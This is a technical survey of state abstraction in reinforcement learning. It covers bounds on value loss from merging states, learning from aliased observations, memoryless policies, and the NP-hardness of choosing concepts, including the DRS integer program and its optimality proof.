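Let h be half the largest difference in V* between two states in the same cell. This is the smallest maximum error possible when approximating V* with one constant per cell. The fixed point differs from V* by at most 2h/(1 − γ). Acting greedily on value estimates with error at most ε loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ), so acting greedily on the fixed point loses at most 4γh/(1 − γ)².

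Van Roy proved that this limit is sharp under uniform weights by giving an example with 2n states. The odd-numbered states form one cell and the even-numbered states form the other. The original example uses costs, which are written here as negative rewards.

- State 1 pays 0 and leads back to itself.
- State 2 offers a choice between moving to state 1 for a reward of 0 and staying for a reward of −c.
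- Every other odd state pays −2h and leads to state 1.
- Every other even state pays 2h and leads to state 2.

The agent should move from state 2 to state 1. The optimal values are then 0 in states 1 and 2, −2h in the other odd states and 2h in the other even states. The best constant approximation is −h on the odd cell and h on the even cell, with error h on each.

When n is large, states 1 and 2 hardly affect the uniform averages. The odd cell appears to give a reward of −2h and lead back to itself, so its estimate approaches −2h/(1 − γ). The estimate for the even cell approaches 2h/(1 − γ). In state 2, moving therefore appears to be worth −2γh/(1 − γ), and staying −c + 2γh/(1 − γ). If c is below 4γh/(1 − γ), the agent stays forever and receives a reward of −c at every step. Its loss is c/(1 − γ), which can be arbitrarily close to 4γh/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9 and h = 0.1, the estimates approach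 −2 and 2, and the agent can lose almost 36 even though no two merged states differ by more than 0.2 in V*.

In the full version, the process occasionally restarts in a random state, and state 1 sometimes leads to state 2, so every state can be reached from every other. For each discount factor, the example requires a large enough n.

The merged states here are close in V* but not in Q*. If we give the other even states a second action identical to their first, the Q-distance for "stay" is c + 2h, which is large. The example therefore shows only one horizon factor when measured by ε. We need a case like D, P and X to show that the squared horizon factor remains when merged states are close in Q*.

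### Weighting states by how often the agent visits them

In both examples, the misleading states get nearly all the weight but are almost never visited. Van Roy showed that one horizon factor disappears from the bound if each state is weighted by how often the resulting policy visits it in the long run. The loss, averaged over states with these same weights, is then at most 2γh/(1 − γ). Under this weighting, the average of the cell estimates over the visited states equals the policy's true average value, so the estimates cannot overstate the policy's value on average.

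In the example with 2n states, the agent spends almost all its time in states 1 and 2 under either policy. Both estimates are then close to 0, and the agent correctly moves to state 1. The same correction works for D, P and X. An agent that leaves D visits P and never X, so the weight belongs on P. The merged cell is then worth 8 and leaving D is worth 7.2, so the planner stays in D.

The weights in this result are defined circularly, because they determine the estimates, which determine the policy, which determines the weights. A consistent solution may not exist. If the agent sometimes acts at random, a solution always exists and the limit grows only slightly, but Van Roy knew of no algorithm guaranteed to find it. Temporal-difference learning, which updates estimates from the states an agent passes through, weights states by visits automatically. It may not converge, but if it does, the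 result satisfies the better limit. That limit covers only the average loss over visited states, while the quadratic limit covers the worst state, although the two measures of loss become comparable as γ approaches 1.

For policies based on concepts, the lookahead matters most. Van Roy's agent uses the merged states only to store values and chooses its action by looking ahead from the true state, so two states in the same cell can get different actions. Closeness in V* is therefore enough for his theorem, but it is not enough for a policy with one fixed action per cell. An agent that has only concept values cannot look ahead this way.

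### Planning for the worst weights

If nobody knows the right weights, a planner can assume the least favourable ones. In *RAAM* (2014), Petrik and Subramanian replace the weighted average with a game against an adversary. Each time the agent takes an action in a cell, the adversary chooses which member state determines the reward and the next cell, to minimise the agent's value. They proposed this because Van Roy's limit is sharp. A loss that grows with 1/(1 − γ)² can exceed the total value available, which grows only with 1/(1 − γ), so for γ close to 1 a policy computed on merged states may be no better than a random one.

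Their limit is 2h′/(1 − γ), where h′ is half the largest difference in value between two states in the same cell under the best policy that uses one action per cell. It limits the shortfall relative to that policy and doesn't include any loss from using one action per cell.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's adversarial value is never higher than its real value. Let π_r be the policy selected by planning against the adversary, and π_c the best policy on the cells. The real value of π_r is at least its adversarial value, which is at least the adversarial value of π_c because π_r was selected for the highest adversarial value. The adversarial value of π_c is at most 2h′/(1 − γ) below its real value, so the real value of π_r is at most 2h′/(1 − γ) below that of π_c.

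Petrik and Subramanian prove that this limit is also tight. On D, P and X, the adversary uses P, the less valuable of the merged states, and the planner correctly stays in D. On the ring, however, the planner cannot tell which action is best. In the cell {1, 2, 4}, the adversary can respond to "go right" by placing the agent in state 4, from which it earns nothing and lands in the same cell. It can respond similarly to "go left" and "stay", so all three actions have an adversarial value of 0. If the planner breaks the tie by staying, the mean value over the four states drops from 9.07 to 5. The theorem allows this drop because the values of the merged states under "go right" range from 8.19 to 9.1, so h′ is 0.455 and the limit is 9.1.

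### Searching over policies directly

A method that improves a policy using its real reward does not need an abstract MDP. Russo (2020), in *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States*, analysed policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of a policy's actions in small steps that raise its expected reward. These methods typically stop at a point where no small change raises the expected reward. If the policy must treat merged states alike, at such a point it takes, in each cell, the action with the highest Q^π averaged over the states it visits. The argument for average Q* therefore also holds for Q^π, and the loss is at most 2ε′/(1 − γ) in every state.

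Here ε′ is the largest difference in Q^π between merged states over all policies on the cells. It is stricter than ε because it includes bad policies. For "divisible by 3" on the ring, an agent that always stays earns 10 from state 1 and nothing from state 2, so ε′ is 10 and the limit is 200. Russo doubts that the proof can work with Q* alone, and he leaves open whether a less strict measure would be enough. The theorem also requires some starting states in every cell.

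He compares this with approximate policy iteration, which estimates the action values of the current policy, averages them over each cell, switches every cell to the action that looks best, and repeats. His example is a row of positions in which moving left gives zero reward and staying gives a penalty that grows along the row. Each position is merged with a twin where the reward for staying is ε higher. The agent should always move, but uniform averaging makes staying look ε/2 better than it is at the original positions. Starting from a policy that stays at every second position, the method switches all of these choices at each iteration and never settles. From the far end, each policy in the cycle moves at most once and then stays where the penalty is large. The loss is at least γε/(4(1 − γ)²) for suitable starting states, even though merged states differ by at most ε under every policy.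 In a simulation with 200 states and γ = 0.99, policy iteration found an optimal policy at its second iteration and then abandoned it, whereas policy gradient converged to an optimal one.

*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2019) gives an algorithm with the kind of guarantee Van Roy lacked, for tasks that end after a fixed number H of steps. The algorithm adds a bonus to the Q-learning estimates of cells that the agent has seldom tried. The agent is drawn to cells it overvalues, and visiting them corrects the estimates. After enough episodes, the average loss per episode is at most about 6εH, which has one factor of the horizon and uses the same Q*-based ε as Abel and colleagues. Setting the bonus requires knowing ε. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) extends the idea to an agent that runs an unmodified optimistic algorithm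 on the merged states without knowing the abstraction error, which again adds a fixed loss per episode.

### Merging states by their rewards and transitions

Since Q* is usually unknown in advance, Abel and colleagues also consider merging states by other measures. In the table, ε is the largest allowed difference between merged states on the chosen measure, N is the number of cells and m is the number of actions.

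| Merged states are close in | Published limit on the value loss |
|---|---|
| Q* | 2ε/(1 − γ)² |
| rewards, and probability of reaching each cell | 2ε(1 + γ(N − 1))/(1 − γ)³ |
| each action's share of the summed Q* | 2ε(m/(1 − γ) + c)/(1 − γ)² |
| Boltzmann probabilities of the actions | 2ε(m/(1 − γ) + c + cε)/(1 − γ)² |

N is the number of ground states in the 2016 proof and the number of cells in Abel's later thesis. Every measure except the one based on rewards and transitions uses Q*. Two of these compare relative values, either an action's share (its Q* divided by the sum of Q* over all actions) or its Boltzmann probability (e^Q* divided by the corresponding sum). The limits for these two assume that the sums differ between merged states by at most cε.

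All three proofs bound the Q-distance and substitute that bound into the main theorem. In the proof for shares, the summed Q* is at most m/(1 − γ), so a difference of ε in the shares changes an action's value by at most εm/(1 − γ). The difference between the sums adds at most cε.

The Boltzmann proof has a gap. It replaces e^x with 1 + x, which is a close approximation only when x is near 0, and later drops the error. A reviewer for ICML, the conference that published the theorem, correctly objected to this step in the submitted version. For example, if γ = 0.9 and two states have action values (10, 0, 2) and (10, 2, 0), their sums of e^Q* are equal, so c can be 0, and their Boltzmann probabilities differ by at most 0.0003. The proof then implies that their Q-distance is below 0.01, but it is 2.

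The bound for model similarity has a third factor of 1/(1 − γ) because a small error in the transition probabilities affects all later rewards. Differences in immediate reward add at most ε to the Q-distance. The probability of reaching each of the N cells can also differ by ε, and that difference multiplies a future value of up to 1/(1 − γ). The Q-distance is therefore of order εN/(1 − γ), and the main theorem multiplies it by 2/(1 − γ)².

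This limit turned out to be too pessimistic. The ICML reviewer pointed out that earlier results on similarity metrics imply a limit smaller by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). In his thesis, Abel credits the same improvement to *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare, 2018), which also identified a mistake in the original proof. Even the improved limit is informative only when ε is very small. Ten concepts can produce 1,024 cells, and with that many cells and γ = 0.99, ε must be below about 0.000005.

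An older result shows why the third factor is unnecessary. Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms* (2004), adapted work by Whitt from 1978 to show that the loss is at most

(2/(1 − γ)) × (e_R + (γ/(1 − γ)) × D × e_T/2).

Here e_R is the largest difference between a state's reward and the average for its cell. e_T is the largest such difference in transition probabilities, summed over the cells the agent might reach. D is the range of rewards in the abstract MDP. The bound has one horizon factor if only rewards differ, and transition errors add a second. *Topology-Aware State Abstraction with Tangle Cores for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) derives a one-step error of the same form for abstractions in which a state can belong partly to several cells.

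The proof compares the abstract MDP with the original directly, without going through Q*. When the models are similar, the abstract MDP predicts the value of every policy on the cells, including the policy that is optimal in the abstract MDP, so the value lost by choosing the wrong policy cannot exceed the errors in those predictions. Closeness in Q* ensures accurate predictions only for optimal behaviour. The agent's own policy may not be optimal, so Abel and colleagues need step three.

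For "divisible by 3" with equal weights, e_R is 2/3, e_T is 4/3 and D is 2/3, which gives a limit of about 93. This is about a quarter of the limit of 380 from the Q* theorem, but still more than nine times the largest possible value.

Similarity metrics measure how far apart two states are, rather than only whether they match. Ferns and colleagues introduced bisimulation metrics in 2004. For each action, these metrics combine the difference in the two states' rewards with the difference in their next-state distributions, and the distance between the states is the largest result over all actions. The difference between the distributions is the smallest average distance, under the same metric, that probability must move to turn one into the other. The distance between two states is 0 exactly when they are bisimilar, and it can be computed from the model without solving for Q*.

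Taylor, Precup and Panangaden, in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms* (2008), extended this to homomorphisms by matching each action in one state with the most similar action in the other. The resulting distance between states never exceeds the bisimulation distance, and both distances bound the difference in V* between two states. If every state in a cell is within distance d of a chosen representative, the cell's value in the abstract MDP differs from the members' V* by at most 2d/(w(1 − γ)), where w ≤ 1 − γ is the weight of rewards in the metric. As with any homomorphism that renames actions, the agent must know which of the merged states it is in to translate an abstract action into a real one.

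## Learning when only the abstract state is seen: proofs and limits

Most of the limits on value loss assume a planner that knows the rewards and transitions. An agent that learns from concepts knows neither. Its problem is also partially observable, because it observes only its cell and different states look the same to it. Starre (2025) calls this difficulty perceptual aliasing in *Lost in abstraction*.

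### Records that depend on past behaviour

In the ring of four states, the concept "divisible by 3" gives the cells {3} and {1, 2, 4}. Two agents always go right from the larger cell but act differently in state 3. The first also goes right from state 3, so it circles the ring and passes through 4, 1 and 2 before it returns. Its moves from the larger cell earn 1/3 on average, and one in three leads to state 3. The second goes left from state 3 to state 2, and every move right then takes it straight back to 3 with a reward of 0. The agents record different transitions and rewards for the same action in the larger cell because their choice in state 3 determines which hidden states they visit.

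Successive records can also depend on each other, even if the agent has no choices to make. *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (Starre, Loog and colleagues, 2022) gives the following example.

| State | Cell | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 with probability 0.6, otherwise 4 |
| 2 | A | 3 with probability 0.4, otherwise 4 |
| 3 | B | 1 |
| 4 | C | 2 |

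An agent that starts in state 1 goes from A to B with probability 0.6 the first time. The second time, the probability is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If the two samples were independent, both would be B with probability 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312. The true probability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, because the agent returns to state 1 after B and again goes to B with probability 0.6.

This matters because proofs about learned models rely on concentration inequalities, which limit the chance that recorded frequencies are far from the true probabilities. The usual inequalities require independent samples. Samples from a single run are not independent even in an ordinary MDP, but Strehl and Littman showed in 2008 that the inequalities still hold. Their proof needs every sample for a given state and action to come from the same distribution, which is not true of samples for a cell. Starre and colleagues show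 that different distributions would not be a problem if the samples were independent. The older proofs fail for cells because the samples are both dependent and differently distributed. An agent with a simulator can avoid the problem by drawing independent samples.

### A guarantee for dependent samples

Suppose the agent has taken action a in cell z n times. Let T_rec(z′ | z, a) be the share of these occasions on which it moved to cell z′. Let s_1, …, s_n be the hidden states in which it acted, and average their true probabilities of leading to z′:

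T_vis(z′ | z, a) = (1/n) Σ T(z′ | s_i, a), summed over i from 1 to n.

These are the transition probabilities of an abstract MDP that weights each state by the agent's visits. Given everything that happened before, each recorded transition has an expected error of zero relative to the true probabilities of its hidden state. Errors of this kind form a martingale difference sequence, and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits their sum without requiring independence. With N cells and a fixed n, Starre and colleagues obtain

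P( Σ |T_rec(z′ | z, a) − T_vis(z′ | z, a)| > u ) ≤ 2^N exp(−nu²/8), summed over z′.

The theorem holds for any behaviour, including a policy that changes during learning. The corresponding inequality for independent samples has nu²/2 in the exponent, so dependence raises the required number of samples about fourfold. For 16 cells, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the agent needs about 11,300 samples of an action in a cell, compared with 2,800 if they were independent. With 1,024 cells it needs about 570,000.

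The agent's records thus approach a valid abstract MDP, though that MDP is not fixed, because T_vis changes with the agent's behaviour. A limit on value loss still applies if it holds for any weights. Starre and colleagues use such a limit to extend the guarantee of R-MAX, an algorithm that builds a model while it explores. R-MAX treats any action rarely tried in a cell as yielding the maximum reward forever, which encourages the agent to try it. After a set number of tries, R-MAX uses the recorded frequencies instead.

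Let r be the largest difference in reward between merged states, and t the largest difference in their probability of reaching any one cell. M is the mixing time, the number of steps a good policy needs for its average reward to come within u of its long-run value. With high probability, R-MAX on the cells comes within 3g + 2u of the best average reward among policies with this mixing time, where

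g = Mr + (M(M − 1)/2) × Nt.

The number of steps it needs is polynomial in N, M, 1/u and the number of actions. Because of merging, it does not depend on the number of ground states. The drawback is the term 3g, which no amount of data removes. With 16 cells and M = 10, this term exceeds 10, the maximum total reward over ten steps, unless t is below about 0.005.

The proof assumes that the agent keeps returning to every state under every policy, and that it knows M and the range of rewards. It also assumes that rewards are deterministic and equal within a cell, though Starre and colleagues expect that this assumption can be relaxed. The requirement that merged states have similar models is harder to drop, because R-MAX follows suboptimal policies while it explores, and its model must predict their value too. Merging states that are close only in Q* does not ensure this, and in 2018 Abel,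 Arumugam, Lehnert and Littman gave an example where R-MAX loses its guarantee on such cells. Closeness in Q* is enough for the optimistic Q-learning of Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, which doesn't use a model.

Recent theory gets simpler results where the reduced problem remains Markov. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) studies agents that see the effects of their actions only after a delay. The usual remedy adds the most recent actions to the state, so three actions and a delay of five steps give 3⁵ = 243 times as many states. Merging states that imply the same belief about the current situation preserves optimality, and the sample bound for Q-learning then no longer depends explicitly on the delay. An appendix to *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that agents with a high-level and a low-level policy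 need fewer samples if each level ignores the details that matter only to the other. The argument starts from a sample bound for ordinary MDPs, so it is justified only if each level remains Markov without those details.

### Few cells or many

An agent with little data may do better with cells that are too coarse, because every cell needs its own data. For example, suppose a one-step task has 16 equally likely states and two actions. In 15 states, action a gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and action b does so with probability 0.4. In the last state, these probabilities are swapped.

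If we merge all 16 states, an agent with plenty of data takes action a everywhere. It loses 0.2 in one state out of 16, or 0.0125 on average. An agent that keeps the states separate will eventually lose nothing. But after one try of each action in each state, it picks the worse action 40% of the time (if it breaks ties at random), for an average loss of 0.08. With the same data, the agent that merges them has 16 tries of each action and loses about 0.04. Keeping the states separate gives a lower average loss only after about 30 tries of each action in each state. The average obscures the merged agent's loss in the last state, which stays at 0.2 however much data it has.

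Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this trade-off for longer tasks. The agent estimates an abstract MDP from a fixed set of data and follows its optimal policy. With probability at least 1 − p, its loss at the worst state is at most

(2/(1 − γ)²) × (approximation error + estimation error).

For rewards between 0 and 1, the two errors are

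approximation error = e_R + γe_T/(2(1 − γ)),

estimation error = (1/(1 − γ)) × √( ln(2Nm/p) / (2n) ).

Here e_R and e_T are the reward and transition errors from Ravindran and Barto's bound, N is the number of cells, m the number of actions, and n the smallest number of samples for any action in any cell. With unlimited data, the bound is larger than Ravindran and Barto's by about one factor of the horizon.

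With γ = 0.9, two actions, p = 0.05 and data spread evenly, four concepts have a lower limit than ten until there are about 2.3 billion samples. The four concepts give 16 cells with e_R = 0.002 and e_T = 0.004, so their approximation error is 0.02. The ten concepts give 1,024 cells and no approximation error. With a billion samples, the limit is 4.7 for four concepts and 6.8 for ten. With ten billion, it is 4.2 for four and 2.2 for ten. Like the limits in the last section, these are for the worst case, and the one-step task suggests that the finer abstraction can do better with far fewer samples in practice.

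In practice nobody knows e_R and e_T, so Jiang and colleagues use a statistical test. It applies when the fine abstraction only splits cells of the coarse one. The test computes the optimal action values Q of the coarse model, and then uses the data in each fine cell to update them once:

average of r + γ max Q(s′, b), with the maximum over actions b.

If the coarse values were right for the fine cells too, this update would change them only by noise. The test therefore selects the fine abstraction if the largest change is at least twice its estimation error (computed with p/3 in place of p), and the coarse one otherwise.

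The guarantee is the same as if one had known which abstraction has the lower limit, except that the error terms are larger by a factor of at most (3 − γ)/(1 − γ), which is 21 for γ = 0.9. The test is conservative. In the one-step task, it would typically keep the single cell until each action had been tried about 400 times in each state, although splitting lowers the average loss after 30 tries.

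Jiang and colleagues extend the result to a chain of abstractions, each refining the one before, provided the test goes through them from coarse to fine. Adding concepts one at a time produces such a chain. Given two different sets of five concepts, usually neither refines the other, so the guarantee does not cover choosing between them. The proof also assumes independent samples, which a single run does not provide.

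An alternative is to compute a policy for each abstraction and evaluate each one on separate data. If those data come from random actions, few runs match the policy being evaluated. With two actions and an effective horizon of ten steps, only one run in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 does. One could instead evaluate the policies on a model of the ground states, but estimating that model requires the large amount of data that merging states was meant to avoid.

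### Policies without memory

A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current observation alone, and concept-based policies are normally memoryless. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy with one fixed action per state. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan showed in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994) that this guarantee fails when the agent cannot tell states apart. Their example, given below with rewards of 1 and −1, has two states merged into one cell.

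| State | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pays 1, leads to 2 | pays −1, stays in 1 |
| 2 | pays −1, stays in 2 | pays 1, leads to 1 |

An agent that sees the state alternates between A and B and earns 1 at every step, for a discounted return of 10 when γ = 0.9. An agent that sees only the cell and always takes A earns 1 at most once and −1 at every other step, so its return is at most 1 − 9 = −8. The same is true if it always takes B. If it chooses between A and B with equal probability, its expected return is 0, which is 8 above the best it can get from a fixed action but still 10 below the optimum. The agent could recover nearly all of this loss by remembering its last action, because A always leaves it in state 2 and B in state 1.

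Finding the best memoryless policy is also NP-hard, as Littman proved and *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports. Unless NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently, no tractable method can guarantee the best policy in every problem. Trying every policy soon becomes impractical, since 16 cells and three actions already allow 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, policies with one action per cell. *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan, 1994) gave a tractable method that searches over randomised policies, and Williams and Singh (1998) adopted the same approach.

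Policy gradient methods suit concept-based policies because they do not require the cells to be Markov. In the two-state example, if the agent takes A with probability x, its expected reward at every step after the first is −(2x − 1)². Small gradient steps therefore lead to x = 1/2. Suppose training stops at x = 0.51 and the designer keeps only the more probable action to make the policy easier to read. The agent then always takes A, and its value falls from about 0 to −8 or below.

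Many policy gradient methods also train a critic, a model that estimates values to make learning less noisy. A critic given only the concepts can bring the problem back. In another example from Singh and colleagues, two observations lead to the same merged cell with no immediate reward. A reward of 2 reliably follows from one of them but not from the other. One-step temporal-difference learning gives both observations the same value, because it estimates both from the value of the merged cell. Estimates based on complete returns avoid this error. A critic given the ground state during training would avoid it too, and the policy would still use only concepts.

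Russo's guarantee for policy gradients describes the policies at which training can stop, but not how long training takes to reach them. Convergence can be slow if training is very unlikely to start in some cell, which may be the case for an unusual combination of concepts. Russo has in mind training in a simulator, where a designer can choose varied starting states. He also shows that taking small steps matters separately from how states are weighted. Approximate policy iteration can do as badly with states weighted by visits as with fixed weights if it still switches every cell to its best-looking action at once.

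### The same cells under a new reward

Q* depends on the reward, so a guarantee based on Q* for one task does not by itself extend to another. On the ring, "even" is a perfect concept when states 1 and 3 both give a reward of 1. If only state 3 gives a reward, the agent should stay in 3 but leave 1, and "even" puts these two states in the same cell. The best rule with one action per cell then has a mean value of 4.75, against an optimum of 9.03. "Divisible by 3", which was the worse concept for the first task, now achieves 8.60.

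Model agreement carries over to more reward functions. If merged states have the same probability of moving into each cell, the abstraction is exact for every reward that depends only on the cell and the action. "Even" meets the transition condition, but the new reward differs between two states in the same cell.

*State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, by Abel, Arumugam and co-authors, proposes a weaker requirement for tasks drawn from a known distribution. With high probability over the tasks, a PAC (probably approximately correct) abstraction merges nearly all pairs of states that satisfy a chosen condition, such as closeness in Q*. The paper combines this with a transitive condition, under which s₁ matches s₃ whenever s₁ matches s₂ and s₂ matches s₃. Closeness is not transitive, because small differences can add up, but having values in the same fixed interval is. According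 to Abel, such abstractions can be computed efficiently and estimated from a finite number of solved tasks, and they preserve near-optimal behaviour in expectation.

If two states match in fewer than 90% of tasks, the chance that they match in all of 29 sampled tasks is below 5%. Ruling out such an error for every pair among 1,000 states takes 153 tasks. Even then, each merged pair may differ in up to a tenth of tasks, and if different pairs differ in different tasks, a large cell may contain some mismatch in most tasks. The method also requires solving each sampled task in full, and *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the guarantee covers only tabular problems, those small enough to list every state. The 2018 paper includes cases in which abstraction makes learning worse.

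Vereecken and colleagues merge states with the same predictions about a set of outcomes that matter across tasks, so the abstraction isn't tied to one reward. They prove that a policy can transfer without loss between tasks in which a fixed plan does as well as reacting to the state, but only to states of the new task whose abstract state also occurred in the old one. Sharing concepts between tasks is therefore not enough. If no door in training was both locked and openable with the agent's key, the policy has not been trained on that combination, even if the abstraction includes both concepts.

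## Choosing concepts by abstraction error: the proofs and the algorithm

Concepts make a policy readable only if there are few of them, so a designer with a large concept bank has to choose. Raman and colleagues treat this choice as an optimisation problem. In the basic version the concept predictors are perfect, so the policy always receives the true yes-or-no values. For a set c of concepts, let g_c(s) be the string of their values in state s, and let π_c be the policy with the highest expected return among those that act on g_c(s) alone. The problem is to

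maximise E[ V^{π_c}(s) ] over all sets c of at most k concepts from the bank,

where the expectation is over starting states.

In CartPole, with 12 concepts and k = 3, there are only 220 possible sets. Raman and colleagues' grid world with a key and a door has 44 concepts, and choosing 11 of them allows 7.7 billion sets. In Pong, choosing 57 of 228 concepts allows about 10⁵⁴. The designer has to train a policy on a set to find its return, which can take hours.

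### Two conditions on the selected concepts

Raman and colleagues therefore look for conditions that a designer can check without training a policy for every set of concepts. The weaker condition, best-action agreement within each cell, requires the concepts to separate any two states with different best actions. The stronger condition, Q* agreement, requires them to separate any two states whose action values differ, even if the best action is the same.

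The stronger condition can require many more concepts. Since k concepts define at most 2^k cells, n states with n different sets of action values need at least log₂ n concepts. If all 819 states in the sea otter model had different action values, a designer would need at least ten concepts. With two actions, a single concept can satisfy the weaker condition if the bank contains one that separates the states by their best action.

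Few banks satisfy the stronger condition exactly with a small k, so Raman and colleagues use its approximate form. Let ε(c) be the abstraction error of the cells that c defines. They carry over the limit that Abel and colleagues proved for state abstraction:

V*(s) − V^{π_c}(s) ≤ 2ε(c)/(1 − γ)².

They state this limit for every state s, which is slightly too strong. π_c has the highest average return over starting states, so it can take any action, however bad, in a cell the agent never reaches from those states. The limit does hold for the average loss over starting states, as does the smaller limit 2ε(c)/(1 − γ).

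### Why the best set is hard to find

Concept selection is NP-hard, like the search for the best memoryless policy. Raman and colleagues prove that this holds even with perfect predictors and known Q*. Their proof is a reduction from weighted maximum coverage, which is NP-hard. In that problem, one is given n weighted items and a collection of sets of those items, and must choose at most k sets that maximize the total weight of the items they cover.

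The reduction to concept selection gives each item i two states, a left state and a right state. Each episode starts in one of these 2n states, chosen uniformly at random, and lasts one step. Going left in the left state of item i gives a reward equal to the item's weight w_i, as does going right in its right state. The wrong action gives no reward. Each set becomes a concept whose value is "yes" in the right states of the set's items and "no" in all other states.

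Now consider any selection of concepts. All left states have the value "no" on every concept, and so do the right states of items that the selection leaves uncovered. These states form one cell. Going left there collects the total weight W of all items, while going right collects only the weight of the uncovered items, so the agent should go left. Every other cell contains only right states, where it should go right. If C is the weight of the covered items, the mean return is

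(W + C)/(2n).

W and n are fixed, so the selection with the highest return is the one that covers the most weight. For example, if k = 1 and three items have weights 4, 3 and 3, a concept that covers the item of weight 4 gives a return of 14/6, or 2.33, while one that covers the other two gives 16/6, or 2.67. A fast method for selecting concepts would therefore also solve weighted maximum coverage.

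The proof doesn't rule out good approximations, and in these tasks they are easy to find. With no concepts, the agent earns W/(2n), which is at least half the maximum. A greedy method that repeatedly adds the concept covering the most new weight achieves at least 63% of the best possible C, so its return is at least about 82% of the best.

Greedy methods can fail on other tasks, where concepts are useful only in combination. Suppose the agent should go left when two binary concepts have the same value and right when they differ, and that there are four equally likely states, one for each combination of values. Neither concept raises the return by itself, but the two together make the policy optimal. A greedy method that measures return would choose any distracting concept with a small benefit of its own before either of them.

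In *Optimal Sensor and Actuator Selection for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Bhargav, Ghasemi and Sundaram (2024) study the related problem of choosing which sensors to install, within a budget, for an agent that cannot otherwise observe its state. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even 1/n of the best achievable return, where n is the number of state variables. This holds even if an oracle supplies the optimal policy for any set of sensors.

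Their proof uses a small task with a hidden state that is A or B with equal probability. The agent can wait, which earns nothing, or bet on A or B. A correct bet earns R at every step from then on, and a wrong bet loses slightly more than R at every step. An agent with a sensor bets correctly at once, for a return of R/(1 − γ). Without the sensor, betting loses on average, so the agent waits forever and earns nothing. Removing a single sensor can therefore eliminate the entire return, whereas in Raman and colleagues' construction the agent always keeps half. The theorem doesn't transfer directly to concept-based policies, because its agents can use their whole history of observations. In Bhargav and colleagues' experiments, a greedy algorithm still averaged more than 70% of the best return.

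Selecting concepts is still hard if we minimise ε instead of maximising the return. If all states have different action values, ε is 0 only when the selected concepts separate every pair of states. Finding the fewest yes-or-no tests that separate every pair of items is the Test Cover problem, which also arises in medical diagnosis and fault analysis. Crowston, Gutin and colleagues (2012), in *Parameterized Study of the Test Cover Problem*, report that it is NP-hard. For n states, a fast algorithm can come within a factor of order log n of the smallest number of tests, but no fast algorithm can do substantially better unless P = NP. If the full bank separates all n states, n − 1 concepts are enough to separate them.

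So no fast algorithm can guarantee an ε within a fixed multiple of the minimum. When the minimum is 0, such an algorithm would have to find a set with ε = 0, which would solve Test Cover.

### The DRS program, line by line

Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS) is an integer program, which means an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. The variable x_j is 1 if the designer selects concept j and 0 otherwise. For each pair of states, Y(s, s′) is 1 if the pair counts as separated and 0 otherwise. With D(s, s′) for the Q-distance between the two states, the program is to

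maximise Σ D(s, s′) Y(s, s′), summed over pairs of states,

subject to four constraints:

1. Σ x_j ≤ k.
2. Y(s, s′) ≤ Σ x_j, summed over the concepts j with c_j(s) ≠ c_j(s′).
3. Y₁ ≥ Y₂ ≥ Y₃ ≥ …, where the pairs are in order of decreasing Q-distance.
4. Σ Y(s, s′) ≥ ρM, summed over the M pairs with π*(s) ≠ π*(s′).

The objective weights each separated pair in proportion to its Q-distance. Because the total Q-distance over all pairs is fixed, maximising the total weight of the separated pairs is the same as minimising the total Q-distance of the pairs that don't count as separated.

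Constraint 1 limits the number of concepts. Constraint 2 defines separation. If every selected concept has the same value in both states, the sum on the right is 0, so Y must be 0. Y can be 1 if at least one selected concept has different values in the two states.

Constraint 3 enforces the ordering. Once a pair fails to count as separated, no pair further down the list can count, even if the selected concepts separate it. Constraint 4 imposes the weaker condition that at least a share ρ of the pairs in which the policy π* takes different actions must count as separated. At ρ = 0 the constraint has no effect, and at ρ = 1 all such pairs must count.

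Without constraints 3 and 4, this is weighted maximum coverage again, with pairs of states as the items and their Q-distances as the weights. Using pairs also solves the problem of concepts that are useful only together. In the task where the agent compares two concepts, suppose the right action earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0. Four pairs of states then have a Q-distance of 1, and each concept separates a different two of them, so even a greedy search would add both concepts.

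Concepts for image classification are often selected greedily. *Language in a Bottle* (2022), for instance, selects k concepts for each class, using a score that favours varied selections of concepts that are each tied to few classes. The score has diminishing returns, so greedy search is guaranteed to score within a constant factor of the best selection. DRS instead uses a solver that finds the exact optimum and can enforce constraint 4, which the greedy guarantee doesn't cover.

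An NP-hard problem may still be manageable at the sizes that occur in practice. No selection can separate two states that agree on every concept in the bank, so the program needs only one representative for each string of concept values. Raman and colleagues counted 1,951 such strings in Pong, which form about 1.9 million pairs. Once the action values were available, DRS ran in under ten minutes in every environment.

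### What the optimality theorem proves

Raman and colleagues prove that, with the ordering constraint and ρ = 0, DRS finds a set with the smallest ε that any k concepts can achieve.

The proof uses the fact that the pairs counted in a set's total always form an unbroken run from the top of the list. Suppose the selected set's run stops just before a pair at distance τ. The set separates every pair at a greater distance but not this one, so its abstraction error ε is τ. Any other set of k concepts with an error below τ would separate this pair and every pair above it. Its run would be longer and its total higher, so DRS would have selected it instead.

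This argument does not depend on the size of the weights. Counting the pairs in the run would select an equally good set, because a longer run always has both a higher count and a higher total distance.

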